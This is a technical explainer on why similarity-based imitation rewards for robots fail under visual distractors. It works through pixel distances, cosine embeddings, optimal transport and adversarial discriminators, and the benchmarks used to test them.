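# Imitation Learning Under Visual Distractors: Why Rewards Based on Similarity to Demonstrations Fail, and What Has Been Tried

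## Clean demonstrations, noisy practice

Imitation learning trains a real or simulated robot from recordings of an expert, so engineers don't have to define a numerical measure of how well the task is done. Many of these methods compute a reward from how closely the learner's behaviour resembles the expert's, and the learner practises until it earns a high reward. When the recordings are video, the method compares images, which show more than behaviour. If the expert performed against a plain backdrop and the learner practises in front of a moving crowd, the crowd can affect the reward. Researchers have proposed remedies since at least 2019, each relying on some assumption about how the two scenes differ.

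### A robot that has to stand up

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, published a set of simulated control tasks that much of this research still uses. One of their robots, the walker, is a torso on two legs that moves only within a vertical plane, rather like a paper puppet. Eighteen numbers describe its physical configuration at any instant: where its parts are and how fast they are moving. These make up the *underlying state*. Six more numbers, each between −1 and 1, drive its joints, and a choice of those six is an *action*. (Some later papers, such as *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), give the walker 24 state numbers, apparently because they count the suite's processed features instead of the raw physics.)

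In the Stand task, the walker earns a *reward* between 0 and 1 at every time step, with higher rewards when its torso is upright and above a minimum height. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards, ranges from 0 to 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), a description of the suite's software, a return of 1,000 is usually out of reach, and anything below 800 is clearly sub-optimal.

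Here the agent sees a camera image, its *observation*, instead of the eighteen numbers. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action from that observation. A single frame does not show speed, so a walker getting up and a walker about to fall can look identical. Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave their policies three successive frames at a time in *DMC-VB*, a benchmark for control from distracting images, and found that this was crucial.

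A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert policy doing the task. It consists of a sequence of observations, often with the expert's actions. Suppose the expert stands up in front of the suite's plain backdrop, while the agent practises with a video playing behind it. The agent gets the recordings but never the true reward for standing, which experimenters use only to score what the agent has learned.

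### Why the expert performs somewhere else

It is often impossible to record the expert in the place where the agent will practise, though doing so would be simpler. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations*, give the example of a real robot arm, which is expensive and delicate, so engineers may have to collect the demonstrations in a simulator that resembles the real workspace but doesn't match it. They call the place where the expert is recorded the *expert environment* and the place where the agent practises the *learning environment*.

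A robot's camera images vary even when the robot and the room stay the same. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) tested how much this matters by making ordinary changes to the scene for policies trained only on clean demonstrations. One condition added a bulb that cast shadows across the workspace, another dimmed the lights, and a third placed a red book and a multicoloured toy tower within the robot's reach.

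Wear can also make practice differ from the demonstrations. In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that two robots of the same make rarely behave identically, because of mechanical faults, a draining battery, a heavier load or a floor with different friction. These conditions change what happens when the robot acts, but they need not change the image.

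### Two processes that differ only in the picture

Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, put the visual problem in a form that separates it from the mechanical one. They describe each environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in steps without seeing the full state. With subscripts for the expert and learning environments, the pair is

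$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}_E, \mathcal{R}, \rho_0, \gamma) \quad\text{and}\quad (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}_L, \mathcal{R}, \rho_0, \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of underlying states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible images. The dynamics $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state after an action, $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is the true reward, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The two environments share all of these and differ only in the observation function, the rule that turns a state into an image. For the same state $s$, the expert's camera produces $x^E \sim \mathcal{U}_E(\cdot \mid s)$ and the agent's camera produces $x^L \sim \mathcal{U}_L(\cdot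 \mid s)$, and these images may not match, a problem called the *visual mismatch*.

Giammarino and colleagues then divide each image into two parts, $x = (\bar{x}, \hat{x})$. The first part, $\bar{x}$, contains the information relevant to completing the task and is common to both environments. The second part, $\hat{x}$, contains the *visual distractors*. A good imitation reward would depend only on $\bar{x}$.

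The dynamics and the true reward are the same in both environments, so the expert's action in a given state is equally good in the learning environment. If the agent could recover the underlying state from each image, it could compare its states with the expert's, and the background would not matter. The whole difficulty is therefore inverting $\mathcal{U}_L$, which assumes that an inverse exists. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran et al., 2024) explicitly assumes that no two different states ever produce the same observation. A video behind the walker is compatible with this assumption, but a black rectangle over the walker's legs violates it, since many leg positions then produce the same image. The agent can at best infer the hidden position from earlier frames.

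The same-dynamics condition is also questionable. Burnwal and colleagues' worn robots violate it outright. The move from simulator to real arm, which Li and colleagues use to motivate the problem, violates it to some degree because simulated contact and friction are only approximately right. The two-process model covers the visual differences between simulator and real arm but leaves out the differences in dynamics.

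### Copying actions, or practising for a reward

There are two broad ways to use demonstrations, and a visual mismatch harms them at different points.

*Behaviour cloning* treats the recordings as labelled examples. For each expert observation $o$ with its action $a$, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make that action more probable by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid o)$ over the recordings. The agent never practises during training. In the running example, the network trains only on images of the walker against the plain backdrop, and first sees the video when it has to make the walker stand up. Small errors also compound, as Burnwal and colleagues explain, because one wrong action leads to a state that the expert never visited, so the policy has no example to follow. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey, therefore warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success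 once the policy runs.

The combined effect can be drastic, and newer architectures have not removed it. *What Matters, When?* (2026) tested ACT, a transformer-based policy that predicts short sequences of actions, on two manipulation tasks. ACT succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of clean trials, but failed every trial with a mixture of distractors in view.

The alternative, usually called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer a reward from the demonstrations and let the agent practise in the learning environment until its return is high. This often takes a great deal of practice, but the policy trains on the noisy images themselves and can get used to them. The methods at issue compute the reward by measuring how similar the agent's observations are to the expert's, which is called a *similarity reward*. Li and colleagues describe how this goes wrong when the expert and agent are both standing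 but the background behind the agent is different. The measured similarity drops, so the agent receives a small reward in a state that deserved a large one. Practice then makes matters worse, because the agent is learning from a faulty signal.

### Kinds of distractor

*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) defines a nuisance as a change to the image that does not alter the task state, the condition for success or the correctness of the expert's action. This definition includes many kinds of change, and a method that handles one kind may fail on another.

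Some visual noise is independent from frame to frame, and some is correlated over time. White noise drawn afresh for every frame can't be predicted from the frame before, whereas the position of a goose crossing the background is a good guide to its position a moment later. Misra and colleagues studied ways of learning image features from video without action labels, including predicting later frames and judging whether two frames follow from one another. They prove that both methods recover the underlying state when the noise is independent across frames. When the noise is correlated over time, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings that include the actions, because the goose is predictable too and nothing in the footage marks it as unimportant.

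Distractors also differ in whether they change during an episode: the background may be a still photograph or a video. Realistic ManiSkill, a set of robot-arm tasks in front of scanned indoor scenes, draws one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout. A still background is perfectly correlated over time, but it can't be mistaken for movement.

Distractors also differ in whether they depend on the agent's actions. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) introduced a formal model of *exogenous* noise, which the agent's actions do not affect and which does not affect the part of the world that the agent controls. Ducks and clouds are exogenous, but the robot's own shadow is not, because it moves whenever the robot does. A method that finds the robot by looking for whatever responds to actions can therefore pick up the shadow too.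 A background filmed by a camera that turns to follow the robot is an intermediate case, because the robot does not affect the background itself but its movement makes the background slide across the picture.

Something the agent's actions don't affect can still be relevant to the task. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. In the task Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target at a random spot. The arm cannot move the target, but the target's position determines the reward, so features that keep only what the agent controls may lose that position. Freed and colleagues also observe that methods which split the image into a task part and a distractor part perform worse when the two interact.

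Finally, the distractors may or may not appear in the demonstrations. Ortiz and colleagues provide recordings with no distractors, still distractors and moving distractors. A walker they trained by behavioral cloning on recordings with distractors kept a high reward when tested with new distractors of the same kind. The running example is much harder because the variation is absent from the expert data, and the agent encounters it only in practice, with no expert to show it what to ignore.

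### The test beds

The original DeepMind Control Suite has a fixed style of camera view, constant lighting and a single static background. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) note in *The Distracting Control Suite* that every change in the picture therefore reflects a change in something relevant, so the suite cannot test whether an agent ignores irrelevant changes. Their extension leaves the physics alone and alters the scene in three ways before the simulator draws it: it replaces the background with real video clips, shifts the colours of all objects, and moves the camera to a new position, angle or distance. Each alteration can stay fixed for an episode or change smoothly within it. The strength of the colour and camera changes is set on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of the background changes by the number of clips. The "easy" benchmark sets both colour and camera to 0.1 and uses four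 clips; "medium" uses 0.2 and eight.

Even these seemingly mild settings sharply reduce performance. Stone and colleagues took agents trained without distractions and blended a video into the usual background. The best agents lost half their score before the video reached a tenth of full strength. Colour changes did the same damage only at an intensity setting of 0.6. Agents trained with all three distractions present also performed poorly. SAC+RAD, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with random image cropping, averaged 836 over six tasks in clean scenes, 270 on the easy benchmark with moving distractions and 89 on the medium one.

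The best scores have risen considerably since. In November 2026, Freed and colleagues reported an average of 701 on the easy benchmark after 500,000 steps, with background clips that the agent had not seen in training. But all these agents received the true reward, so they had to cope with the distractors only when choosing actions. An imitating agent must do the same with a reward that the distractors may also have corrupted, so results from ordinary reinforcement learning on this suite are weak evidence of how well imitation will work.

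The usual test bed for manipulation is Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or picking up an object and moving it. The standard measure is the share of attempts that succeed. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's built-in reward functions had changed without documentation and that published comparisons had mixed the two versions. On a set of ten tasks, one algorithm succeeded 26.2% of the time under the old rewards and 73.6% under the new. Imitating agents do not train on those rewards, but their experts sometimes do, so the version can still matter.

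A raw return is hard to interpret without knowing what a good and a hopeless policy would get. A common remedy is to rescale it:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{J_{\text{agent}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

where $J$ is the average return and the random policy picks its actions by chance. Random play then scores 0 and the expert 1. If, say, random play earns 150, the expert 950 and the agent 550, the agent scores 0.5.

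Researchers can choose different anchors. Ortiz and colleagues define the expert as the first saved policy to reach 95% of the reward at the end of training, but they report some results as a share of what a policy cloned from the full set of clean expert data earns. Stone and colleagues add a more informative floor than random play, a "blind" agent that trains as usual but with its camera turned away from the scene. On their medium benchmark with moving distractions, the sighted agents barely outperform the blind one.

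## How a similarity reward is computed and how noise corrupts it

Researchers have computed similarity rewards in several ways, and noise that barely affects one can ruin another. Raw pixels are the easiest to start with because the arithmetic is short.

### Distances between pixels

*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) uses colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, a common size in this research. Each pixel has three colour values, so a frame is a list of $N = 21{,}168$ numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest reward is the negative sum of the squared differences between the agent's numbers and the expert's.

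Suppose the expert is standing while the agent is slumped, and the slump changes 2% of the numbers by 0.3 each. Call this change in the image $\delta$. In a clean scene the right pose is at distance 0 from the expert's frame, and the wrong pose is at a squared distance of

$$\|\delta\|^2 = 0.02 \times 21{,}168 \times 0.3^2 \approx 38.$$

Now add white noise $n$ to the agent's frame, with a fresh random value of standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number. The squared distance of the wrong pose becomes

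$$\|\delta + n\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta\cdot n + \|n\|^2 .$$

The middle term averages zero. The last term averages $N\sigma^2$, which is about 212 for $\sigma = 0.1$, whether or not the pose is right. The right pose therefore gets an average reward of −212, and the wrong pose −250. Without noise, the whole distance came from the pose, but now the wrong pose increases it by only 18%. The right pose still reliably gets the higher reward if the noise in the two frames is independent, because the gap between their rewards averages 38 with a standard deviation of about 3.

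At $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise takes about 5,300 off both rewards, and the standard deviation of the gap rises to

$$\sqrt{4N\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2\|\delta\|^2} \approx 73 .$$

The mean gap is still 38, so the slumped frame now scores higher than the standing one in roughly 30% of comparisons. This estimate ignores clipping, which would reduce the spread of noise this strong because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, these errors mostly average out over an episode. The average gap over the walker's 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of only 2.3, so a policy that stands throughout would almost always outscore one that slumps throughout.

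Matching one noisy frame to the nearer of two expert frames is easier still, because the same $\|n\|^2$ appears in both squared distances and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference has a standard deviation of $2\sigma\|\delta\|$, about 6 at the stronger noise level, and its mean is still 38.

A fixed change to the scene does not average out. Let $b$ be an image that the learning environment adds to every frame, for instance because the lighting is dimmer. The right pose is then at squared distance $\|b\|^2$ and the wrong one at $\|\delta + b\|^2$, so the wrong pose earns the higher reward whenever

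$$-2\, b\cdot\delta > \|\delta\|^2 .$$

If the slump brightens its 423 numbers by 0.3, dimming the whole picture by 0.2 is enough to put the wrong pose closer to the demonstration than the right one. The squared distance is 847 for the right pose and 834 for the wrong one, in every frame of every episode, because the slump's brightening offsets some of the dimming. A moving leg usually brightens some pixels and darkens others, so the effect of uniform dimming would partly cancel. A background with light and dark patches can correlate with $\delta$, the pixel difference between the two poses, in more ways.

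Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how wrong a pose is. Once the agent's leg no longer overlaps with the leg in the expert's frame, moving it farther away doesn't increase the number of pixels that differ. Li and colleagues reject image distances as a measure of similarity between states and, like most recent work, compare embeddings instead.

### Angles between embeddings

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns an image $o$ into a short vector $\phi(o)$, called its *embedding*. Haldar and colleagues' embeddings have 50 numbers. To compare two of them, a popular choice according to Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, is the cosine cost

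$$c(o, o^E) = 1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o^E)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o^E)\|},$$

which is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The fraction is their cosine similarity.

Suppose that noise in the image adds a random vector to the agent's embedding, $\nu$ times as long as the embedding itself. In a space of many dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to any fixed one. It therefore adds almost nothing to the top of the fraction, but it does lengthen the vector in the bottom, so every similarity shrinks by about the same factor:

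$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu^2}} .$$

If the right pose has a similarity of 1 and the wrong pose 0.9, a noise vector with the same length as the embedding ($\nu = 1$) lowers these to 0.71 and 0.64 on average. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, and noise three times as long shrinks it to 0.03. Individual similarities vary around these averages because, with only 50 dimensions, the noise typically has a component of about 14% of its length along any given direction. At $\nu = 1$, this variation is about as large as the remaining gap.

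A real encoder may not respond to noise so evenly. For a small change $n$ in the image, the embedding moves by about $Jn$, where $J$ is a matrix of sensitivities that depends on how the encoder was trained. If the training recordings all have a plain backdrop, the background never varies, so nothing in the training penalizes sensitivity to it. If the encoder ends up three times as sensitive to the background as to the pose, the background counts for nine times as much in squared distance, relative to the pose, as it did in pixels. An unfamiliar picture can also land in a region where every pose has nearly the same embedding. Pixel distances can't fail in that way, since added noise leaves $\delta$ in the picture.

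An encoder can miss an object that matters to the task even in a scene without distractors. Fu and colleagues used an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs to reward a simulated arm for putting a brown block into a hole. The block was almost the same colour as the table, and the agent learned to copy the demonstrated arm movement without picking up the block.

*See to Touch* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly testing a visual change. Guzey and colleagues trained a four-fingered robot hand to lift a bowl off a stack, using a reward computed from embeddings of camera images. The encoder had been trained on demonstrations from one camera position, and from that position the hand succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. When they moved the camera and retrained the hand, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts after a 2 cm move, 2 after moves of 2 to 10 cm, and 1 after a move of at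 least 12 cm with a change of angle. They attribute the failures to rewards that no longer tracked success. That is plausible, but the same encoder also supplied the policy's visual input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad reward from that of bad visual input. With ten attempts per condition, the drop from 9 to 6 could also be chance, but the drop to 1 is very unlikely to be.

Training the encoder further during practice exposes it to the distractors but doesn't necessarily teach it to filter them out. In reinforcement learning, the encoder is often trained together with a second network, the *critic*, which usually predicts how much reward is still to come. If the background affects the reward, predicting the reward well requires information about the background, so this training can lead the encoder to keep that information.

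### Matching whole episodes

A similarity reward has to match each agent frame with an expert frame before comparing them. The agent may stand up a second later than the expert did, so that frame 200 of the agent's recording corresponds to frame 180 of the expert's. *Optimal transport* finds the correspondence by treating each recording as a pile of earth divided equally among its frames and finding the way to move one pile onto the other with the least work.

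Haldar and colleagues built their method, Regularized Optimal Transport or ROT, on this idea. Take an agent episode and a demonstration of $T$ frames each. The first step is to compute a $T \times T$ cost matrix, where $C_{t,t'}$ is the cosine cost between agent frame $t$ and expert frame $t'$. The second is to find a plan $\mu$, a matrix of non-negative numbers in which $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the amount of earth that moves from frame $t$ to frame $t'$. Each frame holds an equal share, so

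$$\sum_{t'} \mu_{t,t'} = \frac{1}{T} \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_{t} \mu_{t,t'} = \frac{1}{T} \ \text{ for every } t'.$$

The best plan $\mu^*$ minimises the total cost $\sum_{t,t'} C_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'}$, and the reward of each agent frame is minus its own part of the bill:

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} C_{t,t'}\,\mu^*_{t,t'} .$$

Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues point out in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* that if the transport plan is exactly optimal, the rewards of an episode add up to minus the Wasserstein distance between the two recordings. This distance is meaningful even when the recordings have no frame in common.

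Finding the exact plan is slow. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed subtracting a bonus $\varepsilon H(\mu)$ from the total cost, where $H(\mu) = -\sum \mu_{t,t'}\log\mu_{t,t'}$ is the entropy of the plan, which is larger the more evenly the plan spreads the earth. The best plan then has the form

$$\mu^*_{t,t'} = u_t \, e^{-C_{t,t'}/\varepsilon} \, v_{t'} ,$$

with one unknown factor for each row and one for each column. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes how the Sinkhorn algorithm finds these factors. It rescales every row to the right sum, which upsets the column sums, then rescales every column, which upsets the rows a little less, and repeats until both are right to within a small error.

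ROT first trains a policy by behaviour cloning, then trains it further on the transport reward, with a penalty for departing from the expert's actions on the expert's frames. The penalty's weight is the share of stored practice frames for which the critic scores the cloned policy's action above the current policy's, so it tends to fall as the agent improves. On 20 simulated tasks, ROT reached 90% of the expert's performance 7.8 times faster, on average, than the best earlier methods. On 14 tasks with a real arm, after one demonstration and an hour of practice, it succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for cloning alone. The demonstrations and practice shared the same scene in these tests, so the results don't show how well the reward works when the two look different.

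The algebra gives part of the answer. Suppose noise raises the cost of agent frame $t$ by the same amount $a_t$ against every expert frame. The total cost of any plan becomes

$$\sum_{t,t'} (C_{t,t'} + a_t)\,\mu_{t,t'} = \sum_{t,t'} C_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t ,$$

because each row of $\mu$ sums to $1/T$. The extra term is the same for every plan, so the best plan does not change, with or without the entropy bonus. (In the Sinkhorn algorithm, $a_t$ multiplies a whole row by $e^{-a_t/\varepsilon}$, and the row factor $u_t$ absorbs it.) The agent frames keep their partners, and frame $t$ just loses $a_t/T$ of reward. White noise on squared pixel distances behaves almost exactly like this, since $\|n\|^2$ is the same whichever expert frame is on the other side.

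With cosine costs the noise also shrinks the contrast. If it multiplies every similarity in row $t$ by $s_t$, the new cost is

$$C'_{t,t'} = (1 - s_t) + s_t\, C_{t,t'} .$$

The first part is a harmless offset. The second brings the costs in the row closer together, which gives the entropy bonus more influence. Chang and colleagues note that a large entropy weight blurs the plan, and shrinking the costs has the same effect as raising the weight.

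Two frames are enough to see how much this matters. Let the agent reproduce both of the expert's frames, so that right pairings cost 0 and wrong ones cost $d$. The symmetry of the problem makes the factors easy to find, and each right pairing gets

$$\mu^*_{1,1} = \mu^*_{2,2} = \frac{1}{2\left(1 + e^{-d/\varepsilon}\right)} .$$

For $d/\varepsilon = 5$, this is 0.497 out of a possible 0.5, so over 99% of the earth goes to the correct frame. For $d/\varepsilon = 0.2$, it is 0.275, barely above the 0.25 each pairing would get under a uniform plan.

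This hurts the reward twice. Compare the agent that reproduces both frames with one that stays in the first frame throughout. The stuck agent's two rows are identical, so its plan is uniform and its total cost is $d/2$. The good agent's total is $d\,e^{-d/\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{-d/\varepsilon})$. Subtracting, the good agent's advantage in total reward is

$$\frac{d}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

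With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the advantage for good behaviour is 0.49 when $d = 1$ and 0.002 when $d = 0.04$. A 25-fold drop in the contrast between frames therefore shrinks the advantage about 250-fold. This happens because the penalty for a wrong pairing is smaller, and because the plan also pairs some of the good agent's frames wrongly, which adds to that agent's penalty.

Noise that changes the transport plan at one frame can also change the rewards of other frames. Fu and colleagues observe that the reward at one step depends on later steps, because each expert frame can receive only its share of the mass. If a distractor late in the episode causes a frame to be matched to the wrong expert frame, some other frame has to be matched elsewhere, so an early frame can lose reward because of a later distractor.

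Fu and colleagues also point out that plain optimal transport ignores the order of the frames. Standing up and then falling down gets the same score as falling down and then standing up, if the frames are the same. Guzey and colleagues had this problem with their robot hand, whose early frames could match late expert frames. Matching only the last ten robot frames to the expert's final frame raised the number of successes over six tasks from 18 to 44 out of 60. The scene was clean, so bad pairings can greatly reduce success even without visual noise.

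To reduce the effect of unreliable costs, Fu and colleagues average them over several successive pairs of frames. Averaging over $k$ pairs divides the size of independent noise by $\sqrt{k}$, but it does little about an unchanging background. They also restrict the transport plan to frames at similar times. With both changes, their agent succeeded in 61% of attempts on nine Meta-World tasks, compared with 28% to 36% for three earlier optimal transport agents. These tests had no visual mismatch.

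### A classifier as the reward

Another approach learns the measure of similarity during practice. A *discriminator* is a classifier that takes an observation, often together with an action, and outputs the probability $D$ that it came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with $D$. The policy trains to increase the discriminator's errors while the discriminator trains to reduce them, so researchers call this *adversarial imitation*.

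*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the best-known form of adversarial imitation learning. In each round, GAIL runs the current policy, adjusts the discriminator to separate the new data from the expert's, and then adjusts the policy to earn more reward. A common choice of reward is $-\log(1-D)$. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can need up to 25 million frames of practice. Its own version, DAC, needs about a tenth as much on average, because it stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and trains both the discriminator and the policy on it repeatedly. As a result, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past policies instead of the current one.

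To see what an ideal discriminator does, let $p(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ in the expert's data and $q(x)$ its density in the agent's. Training the discriminator maximises

$$\int \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,\big]\,dx .$$

An ideal discriminator can take any value at any $x$, so each image poses a separate problem. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, and therefore

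$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)} .$$

If the agent's images have exactly the same distribution as the expert's, $D^*$ is ½ everywhere and each frame earns $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Putting $D^*$ back into the integral gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p, q)$, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), an introductory text, shows. Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are:

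$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac12\int p\,\log\frac{p}{(p+q)/2}\,dx + \frac12\int q\,\log\frac{q}{(p+q)/2}\,dx .$$

This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$. (Ho and Ermon omit the factors of $1/2$, so their maximum is $2\log 2$.) With an ideal discriminator, GAIL trains the policy to minimize this divergence, apart from a term that encourages randomness in the policy.

If a video plays behind the agent, every agent frame contains some of it and no expert frame does, so $p = 0$ wherever $q > 0$, and vice versa. In the first integral $(p+q)/2$ is then $p/2$, so the logarithm is $\log 2$ throughout, and the same goes for the second. The divergence is therefore $\log 2$ whether the walker stands, crawls or lies on its back. On every agent frame $D^*$ is 0, so the reward $-\log(1 - D^*)$ is 0 too. Even one pixel that is always slightly redder in the learning environment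 separates the two sets of images completely.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyse this problem for networks that generate images. They prove that the divergence between two disjoint sets of images is at its maximum, however close the sets are. An image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, and in this case the slope vanishes. An imitating agent receives the output itself as its reward, and if that reward is the same in every frame, no action brings more reward than any other.

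### What real discriminators do

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, cautions against inferring much about practical training from a theorem about an ideal objective. In adversarial imitation, the gap between the two can help. Images almost never repeat exactly, so an ideal discriminator could separate any two finite sets of them, even with identical backgrounds. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) treats a discriminator that is constant on each set as an inevitable result of training on finite samples. Yet adversarial imitation often works in clean scenes. It can do so because a real network has limited flexibility and training time, and tends to give similar images similar scores, so the agent's score gradually rises as its pose approaches the expert's.

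A visual mismatch limits how closely the agent's images can match the demonstrations. For simplicity, suppose the discriminator's raw score $h$, with $D = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$, is the sum of a pose term and a background term, and that the pose term is 1 for a good pose and −1 for a bad one. If the background term is 0, the reward $-\log(1-D) = \log(1+e^h)$ is 1.31 for the good pose and 0.31 for the bad one, a difference of 1. If an unfamiliar background makes that term −8, the rewards are 0.0009 and 0.0001. The pose still changes $h$ by 2, but the difference in reward is more than a thousand times smaller.

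Much of that loss comes from the reward formula. Another common choice, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, equals $h$. The two poses' rewards then differ by 2 with either background, and the background only subtracts a constant 8.

This helps only if the discriminator has learned something about the pose, and a separable background interferes with that too. The training signal from an agent frame is proportional to $D$, the discriminator's error on that frame. $D$ is near 0.5 for an untrained discriminator. Once the background alone has pushed it down to about 0.0003, the signal is about 1,500 times weaker, and the part of the score that depends on the pose almost stops changing. So the reward can contain useful information if the network learns the pose before it has fully exploited the background, which depends on which is easier to learn.

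Differences in the background usually let the discriminator separate the agent's images from the demonstrations quickly, which leaves the agent little time to learn. Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image generator for 25 passes over its data, until its samples were very good, then froze it and trained a new discriminator from scratch. In some runs, the discriminator separated real from generated images perfectly in fewer than 50 updates. Experiments with two later imitation methods, TRAIL and SeMAIL, showed a similar collapse under visual distractors.

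An agent's first successes can produce images outside both data sets. *Adversarial Support Alignment* (2022) notes that the training objective does not constrain the discriminator on such images. When the walker first stands up in front of the video, the discriminator has trained on standing and on the video, but never on both together. It may well give the new frame a higher score because it resembles the expert's frames. A few updates later, the frame is in the agent's data and its score falls. In a clean scene, standing would keep part of its advantage because expert frames of standing would raise the score of similar images again.

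Practitioners routinely weaken the discriminator on purpose. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents to compare such choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They found that limiting how steeply the discriminator's output can change, or randomly switching off parts of the network, helped on harder tasks. Without limits on the network itself, the best learning rate for the discriminator was hundreds of times lower than the agent's. The discriminators received physical states, not images, and the agent and expert acted in the same environment, so the study doesn't show how weakening the discriminator affects its sensitivity to backgrounds.

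Limiting the discriminator's steepness may not solve the problem, because it makes the discriminator less confident without favouring the pose over the noise. If the raw score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between images, the slump from the pixel example can change it by at most $\sqrt{38} \approx 6$. Mild white noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves an image by $\sqrt{212} \approx 15$, so the discriminator can use it to separate expert from agent by a wider margin than the pose allows.

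According to *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), when training image generators, adding noise to both the real and the generated images makes two nearby sets almost overlap, so the discriminator gives a usable signal again. With visual distractors, only the agent's images are noisy, which reduces the overlap. Adding similar noise to the expert's recordings would restore it, but an engineer has to know what the noise looks like and, for a video background, have suitable videos.

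### When noise changes which policy is best

These failures differ in how hard they are to recover from. Suppose first that the noise simply takes an amount $a_t$ off the reward at each step. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ changes from $J(\pi)$ to

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t a_t\right].$$

If the agent can't influence $a_t$ and all episodes have the same length, every policy loses the same amount of reward on average, so the best policy stays the best. White noise on pixel distances meets the first condition, and so do the row offsets in optimal transport. The agent needs more experience to average out the noise, but because the noise is visible in the image, a critic can learn to predict part of the lost reward and allow for it. Videos that only add to the picture also qualify if they match the expert's backdrop on average. If they don't, the average difference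 acts like the fixed shift $b$.

The condition on episode length matters because an agent that loses 212 at every step can increase its total reward by ending the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the same bias in ordinary adversarial rewards. A reward that is always positive encourages the agent to stay alive, and one that is always negative encourages it to finish quickly, whatever the expert did. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, Orsini and colleagues found that $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than other reward functions unless they corrected for this bias, which they suspect explains much of the difference. A robot may therefore learn to stay upright from a discriminator that has learned only the background. This can't happen with the walker because its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

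Lost contrast is more harmful because it makes policies harder to tell apart. Shrinking every difference in return by the same factor doesn't change the order of the policies, but the number of episodes needed to distinguish two policies grows with the inverse square of the difference between their returns. If the other fluctuations stay the same, a tenfold smaller difference takes a hundred times as many episodes. In the limiting case of a fully separable background and an ideal discriminator, the difference is zero, and no number of episodes is enough.

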